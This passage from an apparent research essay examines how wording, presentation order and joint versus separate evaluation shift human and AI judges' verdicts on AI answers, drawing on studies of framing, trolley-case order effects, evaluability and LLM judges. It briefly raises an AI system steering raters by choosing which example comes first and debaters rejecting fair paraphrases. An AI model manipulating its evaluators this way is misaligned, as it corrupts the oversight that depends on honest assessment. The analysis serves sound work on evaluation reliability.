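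Even then, a changed verdict need not be an error. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) points out that description invariance assumes complete preferences, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose a rater thinks a point of accuracy is worth somewhere between two and three points of clarity, and has no more precise view. An answer that scores 5 on both beats one with 4 for accuracy and 6 for clarity at any weight in that range. But it loses to an answer with 4 for accuracy and 7.5 for clarity by 15 to 15.5 if the weight is two, and wins by 20 to 19.5 if the weight is three. The rater's values do not rank these last two answers. Whoever controls the wording can therefore control which one the rater chooses, even though choosing differently under different wordings contradicts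 nothing the rater believes.

### Hard cases

Suppose one report of a factory accident mentions third-degree burns, and another describes months of skin grafts. A burns surgeon learns nothing from the second description, but a juror who had imagined something like bad sunburn learns how serious the injury was, and should probably award more. An experimenter could separate information from alarm by first teaching every juror how long the treatment lasts and how much it hurts, then checking whether the vivid version still changes their awards. If it does, missing facts can't fully explain the effect. Some would reply that a person can know all the facts about an injury and still not grasp how bad it is.

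Metaphors are also hard to rephrase neutrally. Someone might compare a bank run to a fire in a crowded theatre because each person who rushes for the exit gives the others a reason to rush. Reducing this to "bank runs are dangerous" removes the argument. A fair rewrite would say that each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors more reason to withdraw. But if a writer calls crime a virus without explaining the likeness, the rewriter must either supply a reason or drop the metaphor, and so has to assume in advance whether the metaphor contained a reason.

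Logical equivalence does not make a rephrasing neutral, as technical restatements show. *Information Flow and Impossible Situations* (Sequoiah-Grayson, 2006) explains that in the classical theory of semantic information, logically equivalent sentences carry the same information and logical truths carry none. By that measure, a student learns nothing from a theorem. The theory's originators allowed for a separate notion of psychological information, which could be greater than zero for a logical truth, and an evaluator's verdict depends on this second kind. If a plain warning about mixing two drugs is rewritten as a paragraph of pharmacology and persuades patients less, the reason is their lack of training rather than a flaw in the warning. Asking evaluators to restate the argument before they judge it would catch many such cases.

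Whether a rephrasing of a proof is neutral depends on what the evaluator is asked to judge. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n². A proof by induction checks that 1 = 1² and that adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² gives (n + 1)². A fuller version might explain that each odd number forms an L-shaped border around a square of dots, making the next larger square. Deleting this explanation leaves the theorem just as certain, but it takes away something useful to a reader who needs the picture to follow the proof or wants to know whether the idea would work for other sums.

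Sometimes a rewording should make an argument less convincing. People tend to find "All robins have sesamoid bones, so all birds do" more convincing than "All robins have sesamoid bones, so all ostriches do". But "all birds" is logically equivalent to "all ostriches and all other birds", so the argument about all birds cannot be stronger than the argument about ostriches alone. Anyone who loses confidence after seeing the longer phrase has noticed how much the original wording already claimed.

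### The circularity objection

The criterion was attractive because people can agree that a feature is irrelevant without knowing the right verdict. The circularity objection is that people who call a feature irrelevant are already judging the merits. Suppose two raters judge an AI system's gentle reply to someone with a new cancer diagnosis. One thinks the tone doesn't affect the reply's quality, and would count a version in flat prose as a neutral rephrasing. The other thinks gentleness is part of what makes a reply good, and would count that version as worse. They couldn't agree about the tone without settling much of their disagreement about the reply.

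The difficulty also arises with simple gambles. McKenzie and Sher (2016), in *Gamble Evaluation and Evoked Reference Sets*, discuss a gamble with a chance of winning $9, which people rate as only moderately attractive. Other people rate the same gamble as much more attractive when it includes an added chance of losing five cents, although this makes it strictly worse. The higher rating looks irrational, but the two groups may be answering different questions if the small loss brings a different set of gambles to mind for comparison. It is then hard to say whether the change of context was irrelevant or informative.

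One reply is to decide which details are relevant before anyone sees a verdict, as most people could have done for the applicants' names in the résumé experiment. A debate between AI systems could require both debaters to approve a paraphrase before the judge reads it. But a debater relying on a trick has a motive to reject every paraphrase that removes it, and an honest debater may reject a paraphrase that loses something real. A rejection alone doesn't show which kind of debater made it. Both debaters could also approve a flawed paraphrase because they share a blind spot.

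Using several independent paraphrasers helps identify accidental omissions. If an argument loses its force in only one of five versions, that paraphraser probably dropped something. If it loses its force in all five, separate accidents are an unlikely cause, but even careful writers might share a habit, such as deleting metaphors.

Blind checks can catch some common habits that make a rephrasing less neutral. Checkers who do not know which version is the original, or how anyone judged it, can list the reasons they find in each version. They can also guess what each writer believes, as participants did with the journalist in the experiment by Holmes and colleagues. If their guesses differ between versions, the wording conveys something different about the writer's beliefs, even when the lists of reasons match.

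The test still requires judgment, but the dispute is now about relevance, which is a narrower question than the verdict. This is progress only if people judge relevance more consistently than they reach verdicts.

### How steady are judgments of relevance?

Some moral philosophers, known as intuitionists, hold that we can see directly which facts count for or against an act, even when we are unsure what to do overall. In *Are intuitions about moral relevance susceptible to framing effects?*, Andow (2019) tested whether framing changes these judgments. Most of the six experiments used trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone acts. In one case, pressing a button diverts the trolley onto a track where it kills one person. In another, someone can stop it by pushing a bystander into its path. Participants rated whether the one death counted against acting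 and whether the five lives counted in favour.

Changing the person in the story from "Abigail" to "you" had no detectable effect, but changing the order of the cases had some. In the last experiment, 93% of people who read the button case first agreed that saving five people was at least one moral reason to press the button, compared with 75% of those who had already read about pushing someone. Andow calls the framing effects minor overall, which seems to understate this 18-point gap.

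The disease problem allowed a direct comparison between judgments of relevance and choices. Among 98 participants, 66% chose the certain programme when the description gave the number of lives saved, and 20% did when it gave the number of deaths. Andow also asked whether the programme's outcome for the other 400 people counted against it. When the statement described them as "dying", 92% agreed, and when it described them as "not being saved", 74% did. Three other statements about relevance showed no significant change. On this evidence, wording affects judgments of relevance, but less than it affects choices.

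Between 6% and 40% of participants, depending on the question, rejected statements that intuitionists regard as self-evident. About one in five thought that a death or a rescue counted in one trolley case but not in the other.

Dabbagh (2021), in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, suspected that many participants were answering whether the act was right. Dabbagh repeated two of the experiments with 427 and 399 people, using the old questions and clearer ones. The clearer version first asked what the person in the story should do, then told participants to judge each consideration on its own, and offered only "agree" and "disagree". Agreement rose from 70% to 90% in one experiment and from 66% to 87% in the other. The higher figures were about the same as the share who could work out which of three people was shortest. Inconsistent answers fell by more than half. With the old questions, agreement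 that saving five people counted in favour of pressing the button was 91% when that case came first and 62% when it came second, compared with 95% and 93% with the new questions.

This is encouraging for anyone who needs raters to agree on what is relevant, but Dabbagh changed several things at once, so we cannot tell which change worked. The new statements also called the death "a negative aspect" of the act before adding that the death counted against the act, which nearly gives away the answer. Dabbagh did not repeat the experiment on "dying" and "not being saved", where wording had changed judgments of relevance. All these cases involve deaths, which are obviously important. Andow suspects that framing would matter more where it is less clear what counts, and the tone of a chatbot's reply is surely such a case.

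### Paraphrases written by language models

Testing thousands of verdicts takes more paraphrases than people can easily write, so it makes sense to have language models write them. *Framing Matters* shows one way to check the results. Models rewrote dilemmas to emphasise a particular value, a short or long time horizon, or vivid detail, with instructions to preserve the facts. Another model, GPT-4.1 mini, then scored each rewrite from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Three researchers trained in linguistics and discourse analysis scored a sample using the same rubric. The last column gives the rank correlation between the model's scores and theirs, where 1 is perfect agreement.

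| Criterion | What earns a 5 | Pass mark | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural integrity | All core facts are intact | 3 | 0.62 |
| Framing salience | The intended emphasis is easy to find | 2 | 0.77 |
| Framing purity | There is no explicit advocacy | 3 | 0.75 |
| Naturalness | The text is fluent | 2 | 0.81 |

On average, the model's scores were within about a quarter of a point of the human ones, but most scores were above 4, which left little room for disagreement. The correlation was weakest for structural integrity, which matters most in a neutral rephrasing. The pass marks are also lenient, since a rewrite can pass with one or two minor details added or removed and with one clear instance of advocacy.

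The rubric rewards noticeable framing because its benchmark needs it. Someone who wants neutral paraphrases should reverse that criterion and look for rewrites with no detectable emphasis. The rubric also has no criterion for what a reader could infer about the writer. In one example where the facts are supposed to stay the same, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which drops the claim that the ideology is harmful.

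Ordinary paraphrases provide a useful baseline. The researchers made them by translating texts into another language and back, then tested them on three small language models. Paraphrasing the scenarios changed 18% to 22% of decisions on average, while emphasising a value changed 36% to 47%. Vivid rewrites of the options changed 9% to 17%, no more than plain paraphrases of the options did, so without the baseline these changes would have looked like an effect of vividness.

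A rewrite can score highly even if it changes the reasons for or against a choice. In one dilemma, sacrificing a child would certainly prevent a disaster that might end civilisation. One rewrite received full marks on every criterion but described the sacrifice as "the one action that will prevent it". The original never ruled out other ways to prevent the disaster, and the lack of any alternative is a strong reason in favour of the sacrifice. A checker asked to list every claim in the rewrite that is missing from the original would be more likely to catch this than one asked for a score out of five.

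## Order effects and legitimate updating

An order effect is any change in verdict that comes from the sequence of the same items or reasons. It needs an explanation before it counts as a sign of exploited judgment, because an evaluator may learn something from the first item that bears on the second, and a verdict that changes for that reason isn't a mistake. Reordering does avoid one problem with rewording, since it keeps every sentence of the original and nobody has to decide whether a paraphrase dropped a reason.

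### When order should not matter

Suppose an evaluator gives a report even odds of being reliable. One check finds that a quotation is accurate, which is three times as likely for a reliable report as for an unreliable one. Another finds an arithmetic slip, which is half as likely for a reliable report. By Bayes' rule, the quotation triples the odds of reliability and the slip halves them.

| Order of the findings | At the start | After one finding | After both |
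|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation, then slip | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Slip, then quotation | 50% | 33% | 60% |

Both orders end at odds of 3 to 2, because the order of multiplication makes no difference. The findings don't have to be independent. Write H for the report's being reliable, and E and F for the two findings. Then

P(E and F | H) = P(E | H) P(F | H and E) = P(F | H) P(E | H and F),

and the same holds if H is false, so the final odds depend only on the pair of findings.

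The total update is the same in either order, but how much each finding contributes may depend on the order. If two news stories rely on the same anonymous source, whichever one the evaluator reads first accounts for the whole update, and the other adds nothing. A reordering check should therefore compare verdicts after the evaluator has seen all the evidence.

Sometimes the order is itself evidence. In *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, Horne and Livengood (2017) consider a child who sees her mother laugh and then scowl. They ask whether she has had two experiences or a single experience of a laugh turning into a scowl. If it is a single experience, a scowl followed by a laugh is different evidence, and she need not draw the same conclusion from it.

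Ignoring order can also be an error. Suppose Anna always reports a car when there is one, but when there is no car, she still reports one a fifth of the time. Ben never reports a car that wasn't there, but he fails to report half of those that were. They make the same errors whether they are watching the street or passing on what they heard. If Anna watches and tells Ben, his report of a car multiplies the odds that there was one by 5, compared with 3 for Anna's report if Ben watches and tells her. In an experiment on hearsay where swapping two witnesses changed the value of the testimony, 49% of lay participants wrongly said that order had no effect, and 25% identified the better order.

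### Uncertain evidence

Bayes' rule in its simple form assumes that the evaluator becomes certain of each piece of evidence. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for cases where they don't, such as inspecting a signature on a blurred scan. If a look at the scan changes the probability of E to P_new(E), the new probability of H is

P_new(H) = P(H | E) P_new(E) + P(H | not E) P_new(not E).

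An evaluator believes a contract is 90% likely to be valid if its signature is genuine and 10% likely if it is not. The evaluator starts out 50% confident that the signature is genuine. A first look raises that confidence to 80%, which makes the contract 74% likely to be valid. A second look, in better light, lowers the two probabilities to 30% and 34%. If the same two updates come in the opposite order, the probabilities end at 80% and 74%. Jeffrey's rule therefore does not commute, as the order of the updates can change the result.

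Lange (2000), in *Is Jeffrey Conditionalization Defective By Virtue of Being Non-Commutative?*, argues that this order dependence is harmless because reversing the updates does not reverse the experiences behind them. The arithmetic supports Lange if each look multiplies the odds by a fixed amount. The first look multiplied the odds of a genuine signature by 4, and the second divided them by about 9, taking them from 4 to 1 down to 3 to 7. Had the evaluator taken the second look first, E would have fallen from 50% to about 10%, and the other look would have raised it to 30%, the same final value as in the original order. A look that took E only from 50% to 30% would have been a much milder experience than the evaluator's second look.

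Cassell (2019), in *Commutativity, Normativity, and Holism*, replies to this defence that if experiences are what ought to commute, then Jeffrey's rule takes the wrong inputs. The figure of 30% reflects both what the evaluator saw and what they believed beforehand, so it isn't a record of the evidence alone. On Cassell's view, the rule is defective either because its inputs fail to commute or because they are the wrong kind of input. Whoever is right, a tester has to swap the material that raters read, because swapping the probabilities they report would not reproduce the same evidence in another order.

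### How people update on simple evidence

A card game is a good test of whether people satisfy order independence at all, because it depends little on trained intuition or subtle cases. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, recruited 240 people online and paid them for accurate predictions. In one version, deck A held six blue cards and four orange ones, and deck B held four blue and six orange. A spinning wheel selected a deck. Participants then drew four cards, replacing each one, and after each draw reported the probability that they had deck A.

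After two blue cards and one orange, the correct answer is 60%, and reports averaged 58%. Reports differed by only 0.2 percentage points between orange-first and orange-second sequences, but were 9 points lower when the orange card came last. With three blue cards and one orange, putting the orange card last also lowered reports, by about 10 points.

These averages combine a majority who showed almost no order effect with a minority, between a quarter and a third of participants, who overreacted to a conflicting card at the end. In this minority, the order effect ranged from 25 to 57 points depending on the version and the number of cards. They often reported that the orange deck was more likely even though most of their cards were blue, and one more blue card was enough to correct the error. Forgetting can't explain it, because the screen showed every card drawn so far. The true share of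 people who overreact may be higher, since Sarnoff's main sample excludes anyone who made mistakes in half or more of their decisions.

Sarnoff also tested whether people treat a belief they have built up themselves the same way as one they are given. A participant who has reached 70% by drawing cards should respond to the next card exactly as if the experimenter had set the starting probability at 70%. Even those who passed the order test failed this one, giving reports up to 15 points more extreme when they had built up the belief card by card. An evaluator whose verdict doesn't change when the evidence is reordered might therefore still be more confident after reading it piece by piece than after reading an equivalent summary.

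Order effects also depend on how often the evaluator has to answer. In a mock-jury experiment with 159 participants, people who gave a judgment after each set of evidence put too much weight on the latest set, which psychologists call a recency effect. Those who judged once at the end showed no order effect. Training may help less than a change of procedure. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, a 1993 paper, reports significant recency effects from inconsistent evidence even after training meant to help people understand the task.

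### Philosophers and the trolley problem

If practice at weighing arguments protects people from order effects, professional philosophers should be less susceptible to them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them doctorates, with 921 who had graduate degrees in other subjects.

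Each participant rated two trolley cases, in random order, from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). One was Switch, in which someone diverts a runaway boxcar towards a single person. The other was either Push, in which someone shoves a hiker into the boxcar's path, or Drop, in which a lever opens a trapdoor beneath the victim.

| Case | Average rating when first | Average rating when second | Difference in standard deviations |
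|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

Ratings of Switch moved the most, from slightly good to slightly bad. This shift also changed how many people saw a moral difference between the cases. Of those who read Switch before Push, 24% gave both the same rating, compared with 45% of those who read Push first. The figures for Switch and Drop were 46% when Switch came first and 70% when Drop came first. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found no significant difference between philosophers and the comparison group in the size of these effects.

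Participants then answered two problems modelled on the disease problem, one worded in lives saved and the other in deaths. On the first problem they saw, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the text counted deaths and 32% when it counted lives saved. Among the other participants, the figures were 83% and 43%. On the second problem, answers shifted towards those people gave to the opposite wording when it came first. This is evidence against Mandel's view that people sensibly read the numbers as minimums, because each wording should then have had the same effect in either position.

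Half the participants were asked to consider arguments on both sides, variants of the case and other ways of describing it, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question. They took about twice as long over the trolley cases, with a median of 98 seconds for the first one compared with 49, yet neither the order effects nor the framing effects shrank. About 20% of the philosophers claimed expertise on trolley problems and the related moral principle, and 40% said they had held a stable opinion before the experiment, but neither group was more consistent than the rest. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% rated the two trolley cases equally when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The specialists' larger shift could be chance, but it gives no sign that they were less affected by order.

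The evidence that order changes people's principles is weaker. The Doctrine of the Double Effect holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect. In a 2012 experiment, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that 62% of philosophers endorsed the doctrine after reading Switch before Push, compared with 46% after the opposite order. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, with no detectable order effect. Only 66 of the 2015 philosophers were in conditions close to the original and had not heard of such research, which was too few for a proper comparison.

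The cases people read affected whether they endorsed some principles. Among philosophers, 32% of those who had read Drop said it was morally better to harm someone in a personal, face-to-face way than impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had read Push. Among non-philosophers, 60% endorsed the Doctrine of the Double Effect after reading Push and 50% after reading Drop, although the doctrine treats the two cases alike.

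### From order effects to unreliability

Some philosophers conclude from such findings that we should not trust intuitive verdicts about cases. The argument has three premises.

1. Reading one case first changes people's verdicts on another.
2. The order in which someone reads the cases has no bearing on whether either act is right.
3. Verdicts that change with something that has no bearing on their truth are unreliable.
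4. So verdicts about these cases are unreliable.

Horne and Livengood object that the term "order effect" covers two things. An updating effect occurs when participants judge each item as it is presented, and a genuine ordering effect occurs when they have seen every item before judging any. The shift in Switch is an updating effect, because the people who gave it an average of 3.2 had not yet read Push or Drop, and those who gave it 4.2 had. Someone might decide after reading Push that using a person's death to save others is wrong, wonder whether Switch is really so different, and judge it more harshly. The change in verdict alone does not show that this reasoning is bad.

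Horne and Livengood think the evidence for premise 1 is weak when it comes to genuine ordering effects. They also think premise 3 would count against memory, perception, testimony and deliberation, since order affects those too, and hardly anyone wants to give up all of them.

*Transfer effects between moral dilemmas* (Wiegmann and Waldmann, 2014) also gives a detailed account of what a reader might take from the first case. It begins with an ambiguous drawing in which most people see four prongs. If they have just looked at a similar drawing that clearly has three, they see three. Switch is ambiguous in a comparable way. Diverting the train saves some people and kills another, and neither outcome causes the other, so a reader can attend to the rescue or to the killing. In Push, the victim's death stops the train, so a reader can think about the killing without the rescue, but cannot work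 out how the rescue happens without thinking about the killing.

The theory predicts that reading one case first will shift the verdict on a second if the two cases normally receive different verdicts and the reader can pick out, in the second, the causal path that the first made prominent. Push makes killing prominent, and Switch has a separate path that leads to a killing, so reading Push first should make Switch look worse. Reading Switch first should not change the verdict on Push, because Push has no separate path to the rescue. Several earlier experiments found this asymmetry. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found a small shift in Push too, so the theory does not seem to explain the whole effect.

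On this account, the first case draws attention to a real feature of the second, since somebody does die in Switch. That doesn't settle whether the reader then judges better. Wiegmann and Waldmann mention an anti-piracy advertisement that shows people stealing a car and a television before it calls downloading a film stealing. The comparison gives a reason to see downloading as stealing, but it also draws attention away from the differences, such as the fact that the film's owner still has the film. An AI system could steer a rater in the same way by choosing which example to put first, without writing a false sentence.

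Schwitzgebel doubts that many of the philosophers learned anything from so short an experiment that would justify changing their minds about such famous cases. He also points out that the question about the Doctrine of the Double Effect came after both trolley cases, so the 2012 result was a genuine ordering effect by his critics' own definition. This was the best answer to the learning objection, but the 2015 experiment did not reproduce the result. He answers the worry about perception and memory by arguing that the importance of the effects depends on how large and common they are, and that shifts of 10 to 20 percentage points are a concern. He claims only that a philosopher's opinion is unstable from one occasion to the next, not that reading one case permanently changes it.

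The philosopher Regina Rini raised another difficulty, that someone who has taught the trolley problem for years should remember their view, so those whose answers changed with the order probably had no settled view. That would be harmless as long as they knew it and did not build theories on those verdicts. Schwitzgebel answers that order affected people who reported stable opinions as much as the others. Rini doubts these reports, because few professionals like to call their opinions unstable.

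Order effects also vary from case to case. In one well-known thought experiment, a man's beliefs about the temperature are always right after a blow to the head, but he doesn't realise this. Readers say whether he knows that it is 71 degrees. Early experiments suggested that people were more willing to say that he knows after reading about a lucky guess than after reading about a chemist who clearly knew her subject. When 1,626 people answered on a five-point scale, their average agreement was 3.53 after the lucky guess and 3.47 after the chemist, practically no difference. With a yes-or-no question and a smaller sample, 57% said that he knew after the lucky guess and 41% after the chemist.

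An experimenter can separate learning from a true order effect by letting participants revise both verdicts after reading both cases, when everyone has the same information. If the gap between the order groups closes, their first verdicts differed because people knew different things when they gave them. If the gap persists, learning the content of the cases cannot explain it.

### Pairs of AI outputs

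A rater who reads two AI answers before choosing between them is in the second situation. Both answers are in view whichever came first, so if swapping them changes the choice, new information is not the reason. Let s(a, b) be the rater's score when answer a comes first and b second, with positive numbers favouring whichever came first. The two orders together yield two quantities:

content part = ½[s(a, b) − s(b, a)]

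order part = ½[s(a, b) + s(b, a)].

Suppose a rater prefers the first answer by 6 points when a comes first and by 2 points when b comes first. The content part is 2 in favour of a, and the order part is 4 in favour of the first position. Whenever the order part is larger in absolute value than the content part, the same position wins in both orders.

The split also works for choices by groups of raters, if we use log-odds as the score. If 75% choose a when it comes first and 55% choose it when it comes second, then s(a, b) is 1.10 and s(b, a) is −0.20, so the content part is 0.65 and the order part is 0.45. The order part acts as a constant bonus for the first position, added to the gap r_A − r_B in the Bradley-Terry formula. Without the bonus, about 66% would choose a. Between two equally good answers, the bonus would lead about 61% to choose the first. A large content part doesn't show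 that the judgment was sound, because raters who favour a for its length will do so in both positions.

The order in which replies are presented can greatly distort an automated evaluator's measured accuracy. In *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, Kirin (2026) trained a small neural network to predict which of two replies a person had preferred, using a language model's internal activations as it read them. In the first version of the work, Kirin always put the preferred reply first when testing the network and reported an accuracy of about 95%. Kirin later rechecked all 8,552 test pairs and got 94.9% in that order and 19.2% with the replies swapped. The network favoured whichever reply came first in 76% of pairs. On average, the part of its scores due to order was 1.5 times as large as the part due to content, and the content part alone picked the preferred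 reply only 64.7% of the time.

An earlier check had missed this bonus because adding the same amount to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. Kirin had swapped the replies in 100 pairs and found a correlation of −0.94 between the scores for the two orders, which looked like good behaviour. Random order would not have solved the problem, because it balances the bonus across pairs without removing it from any single score. At that stage of training, the network would have scored 57.1% with random order, compared with 64.7% when Kirin combined both orders of each pair. The bonus did not come from the people who supplied the preferences, because Kirin shuffled the replies during training. It had disappeared by the fourth of five passes through the data.

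Position bias is harder to measure in people, who may remember a pair when they see it again. Experimenters can show each order to a different group, but this gives only an average across raters. If half the raters favour whichever answer comes first and half favour whichever comes second, the average order effect may be close to zero. An average can also hide how much the size of the effect varies between people. Among Sarnoff's card players, a minority with large errors produced nearly all of the average effect.

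Horne and Livengood cite research on order effects in taste tests, aesthetic preferences and judgments of duration, so people comparing chatbot answers are probably affected too. The direction is hard to predict, because the card players and mock jurors gave too much weight to what came last, whereas Kirin's network favoured what came first. None of these studies measured the size of the bias for two chatbot answers on a screen. It should matter most when the answers are closely matched, because even a small bonus can then exceed the content part.

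The effect of position bias on a reward model depends on how developers order the answers. If the order is random, the bias mostly adds noise to the preferences the model learns. If the newer system's answer always comes first, a bias toward the first answer raises that system's scores, and the model learns the increase as if it reflected quality.

When raters score answers one at a time, the order can affect the scores because raters learn from what they read. Suppose a rater gives the first answer to a medical question 5 out of 5, then reads a second answer that mentions a dangerous drug interaction the first left out. The rater would have scored the first answer lower if they had read the second one beforehand. The remedy is to let them go back and revise the score.

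## Joint and separate evaluation

Psychologists call it joint evaluation when people judge options side by side, and separate evaluation when they judge each option alone. People's ranking of two options can reverse between these modes even when they give the same kind of response in both, such as a price. These reversals differ from those between choosing and pricing, where the kind of response changes.

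### The evaluability hypothesis

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary and planning to spend between $10 and $50. One group saw two dictionaries and said how much they would pay for each. Two other groups each saw only one of them.

| Dictionary | Average price when seen alone | Average price when seen together |
|---|---|---|
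| 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |

The $4 gap between the two groups who each saw only one dictionary could be chance, but the reversal as a whole is too large to be chance.

Hsee's explanation is that most students had no idea whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but they could tell that a torn cover is a defect without seeing another dictionary. Students who saw one dictionary therefore judged it mainly by its cover. Those who saw both could tell that one had twice as many entries, so they gave the number of entries more weight. More generally, under the evaluability hypothesis, an attribute that is hard to judge alone counts for more in joint evaluation, and one that is easy to judge alone counts for more in separate evaluation. If a reversal occurs, the option that is better on the hard attribute wins in joint evaluation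 and the other wins in separate evaluation.

If this is right, making the hard attribute easier to judge should remove the reversal. Hsee tested this with two CD players. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% sound distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01%. Students knew that less distortion was better, but few could tell whether either figure was good. They offered more for the low-distortion player when they saw both, and more for the 20-disc player when they saw only one. Hsee then told other students that distortion in most players on the market ranged from 0.002% to 0.012%. These students offered more for the low-distortion player whether they saw both players or only one.

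Separate evaluation can even make people value an option less because it includes more, which Hsee (1998) calls the "less is better" effect. In one experiment, people who saw only one dinnerware set judged a set of 24 intact pieces more favourably than a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones, even though a buyer could throw the broken pieces away and still have the larger set. People who saw both sets together preferred the larger one.

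### Which mode shows the true preference?

The dinnerware result supports joint evaluation, which lets people see that one option contains everything useful in the other. But comparison can draw attention to differences that will not matter later. Someone comparing two CD players may pay extra for the one with less distortion and never hear the difference at home, where there is no second player to compare it with. *General Evaluability Theory*, a later extension of this research, covers such mistakes, in which people mispredict how sensitive they will be to a difference.

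Separate evaluation is closer to how people use most products, but it doesn't reliably predict their experience either. The number of entries barely affected the price, but the owner of the smaller dictionary will eventually look for a term it doesn't include.

In some cases neither verdict looks like a mistake. Hsee describes an earlier experiment in which people evaluated ways to settle a dispute with a neighbour. When they compared two settlements, most preferred getting $600 while the neighbour got $800 to an even split of $500 each. When they rated each settlement alone, most rated the even split higher. A person can reasonably care about both the $100 lost by splitting evenly, which is obvious in the comparison, and the inequality, which stands out when the uneven settlement is seen alone.

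Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, concludes that neither joint nor separate evaluation is reliable in general. People neglect what they cannot assess when they see an option alone, and they may give too much weight to whatever distinguishes two options when they see them together. A seller can exploit the first weakness by showing a product alone to hide its shortcomings, and the second by choosing a rival that makes a trivial advantage look decisive. Sunstein argues that the better mode depends on the aim, such as consumer welfare or preventing discrimination. Judging an option against the full range of alternatives would often be better than either mode, but it is seldom practical.

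Joint evaluation gives evaluators more information, but the second option is only one example, and whoever chooses it can influence the judgment. A dictionary with 10,000 entries looks small beside one with 20,000 and large beside one with 5,000. Hsee's sentence about the market gave students the range without letting anyone influence them by choosing the comparison.

### What a reversal reveals about exploitation

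An evaluator who sees two options together may learn something about the first from the second, so moving from separate to joint evaluation can change the information available as well as its presentation. A reversal can therefore occur without violating the invariance criterion, just as a verdict can properly change after someone reads a second trolley case. Giving evaluators the relevant background in both modes, as Hsee did, helps to show whether missing information caused the reversal. If the reversal disappears, they had lacked information; otherwise, they may be weighing the same information differently.

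Even a persistent reversal doesn't show which verdict was exploited. Suppose a rater scores two summaries of a medical trial separately. The smoother one leaves out a serious side effect, but the rater doesn't know this and gives it 6 out of 7 and the other 5. Side by side, the rater notices the omission and chooses the other summary. The separate scores were the exploited verdict in this case. Now suppose that two summaries are equally complete and one scores 6 against 5 because it is slightly clearer. When they appear together, the rater chooses the other because it sounds more confident. This time the choice is the exploited verdict. In both cases the data show a higher score for one summary and a choice of the other, so telling them apart requires deciding whether the feature that changed the verdict was relevant.

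### Scores and choices of the same AI answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared the two kinds of feedback on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open language model. Some crowd workers scored single answers from 1 to 7, and others chose the better answer in each pair or called the two equal. The scores and choices disagreed on about 59% of pairs. In 45% of all pairs, one method produced a winner and the other a tie, and in 14% the two methods produced opposite winners.

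Much of the mismatch between scores and choices may be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also found that one worker's choice matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. By the same measure, scores and choices agreed about 63% of the time. The comparison is imperfect, because the verdicts from scores and from choices each combined three workers' answers and should have been steadier than one person's. Individuals are inconsistent too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 10 people repeated choices between AI answers after three days and favoured the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons.

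Bansal and colleagues came closer to Hsee's design by comparing 1-to-7 scores given to two answers side by side with scores given to each answer alone. The two sets of scores disagreed on 58% of pairs, although both took the same form. The researchers do not say whether people or an AI model gave the side-by-side scores, and this comparison also lacks a test of how often the same method would disagree with itself if repeated.

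The paper's evidence about which features people favor in each mode is thin and partly contradictory. The abstract reports that people gave denser answers higher scores but preferred accuracy when choosing, yet one of the detailed examples shows the opposite pattern. Both answers in it broke the instructions for writing a fill-in-the-blank question. Two of three people preferred the longer answer, and one of them called the shorter one "kind of boring in comparison". The people who scored the longer answer alone gave it 1 or 2 out of 7 for ignoring the instructions, while the shorter one got 4 or 5. A fault that both answers share does not help a rater choose between them, so the rater may choose by style.

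The method also affected which AI system looked best. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores from GPT-3.5 and another on its choices, then used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people chose between these answers and those of a reference model, the choice-trained model raised the win rate from 34% to 45%, and the score-trained model raised it to 39%. When people scored the answers instead, the gains were about 4 percentage points for the choice-trained model and 5 for the score-trained model. A developer who trains and tests with the same kind of judgment may therefore overestimate the improvement.

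### AI judges

The clearest evidence that choices between answers are easier to exploit than separate scores comes from language models acting as judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took an answer that a judge had rejected and had another model rewrite it to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering, with instructions to leave the facts unchanged. The judge's preference switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when it chose between the two answers, and in 9% when it scored them separately. All three kinds of rewriting had nearly the same effect.

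A judge that gives most answers the same score will also rarely switch, so stability may partly reflect a failure to distinguish between answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers, both by scoring each answer separately and by choosing between the two directly. The separate scores tied in 59.8% of pairs, and the direct choices tied in 3.9%. Judged by reference scores supplied with the data, separate scoring achieved 21.1% of the possible improvement over picking at random, and direct choice achieved 61.2%. Some pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made both figures higher. But even where the separate scores tied and the reference scores did not, GPT-5's direct choices were right about 78% of the time, so it could detect differences that its separate scores did not show.

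Bluntness does not explain all of Tripathi and colleagues' results. In another test, they asked judges only whether answers followed formatting instructions, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. Making the worse answer more assertive greatly reduced the accuracy of choices but hardly affected scores. This fits the evaluability hypothesis. A judge can count paragraphs without seeing a second answer, so a comparison adds little useful information, but it does add a contrast in tone. The overall quality of an open-ended answer is harder to judge in isolation, so a comparison can help more.

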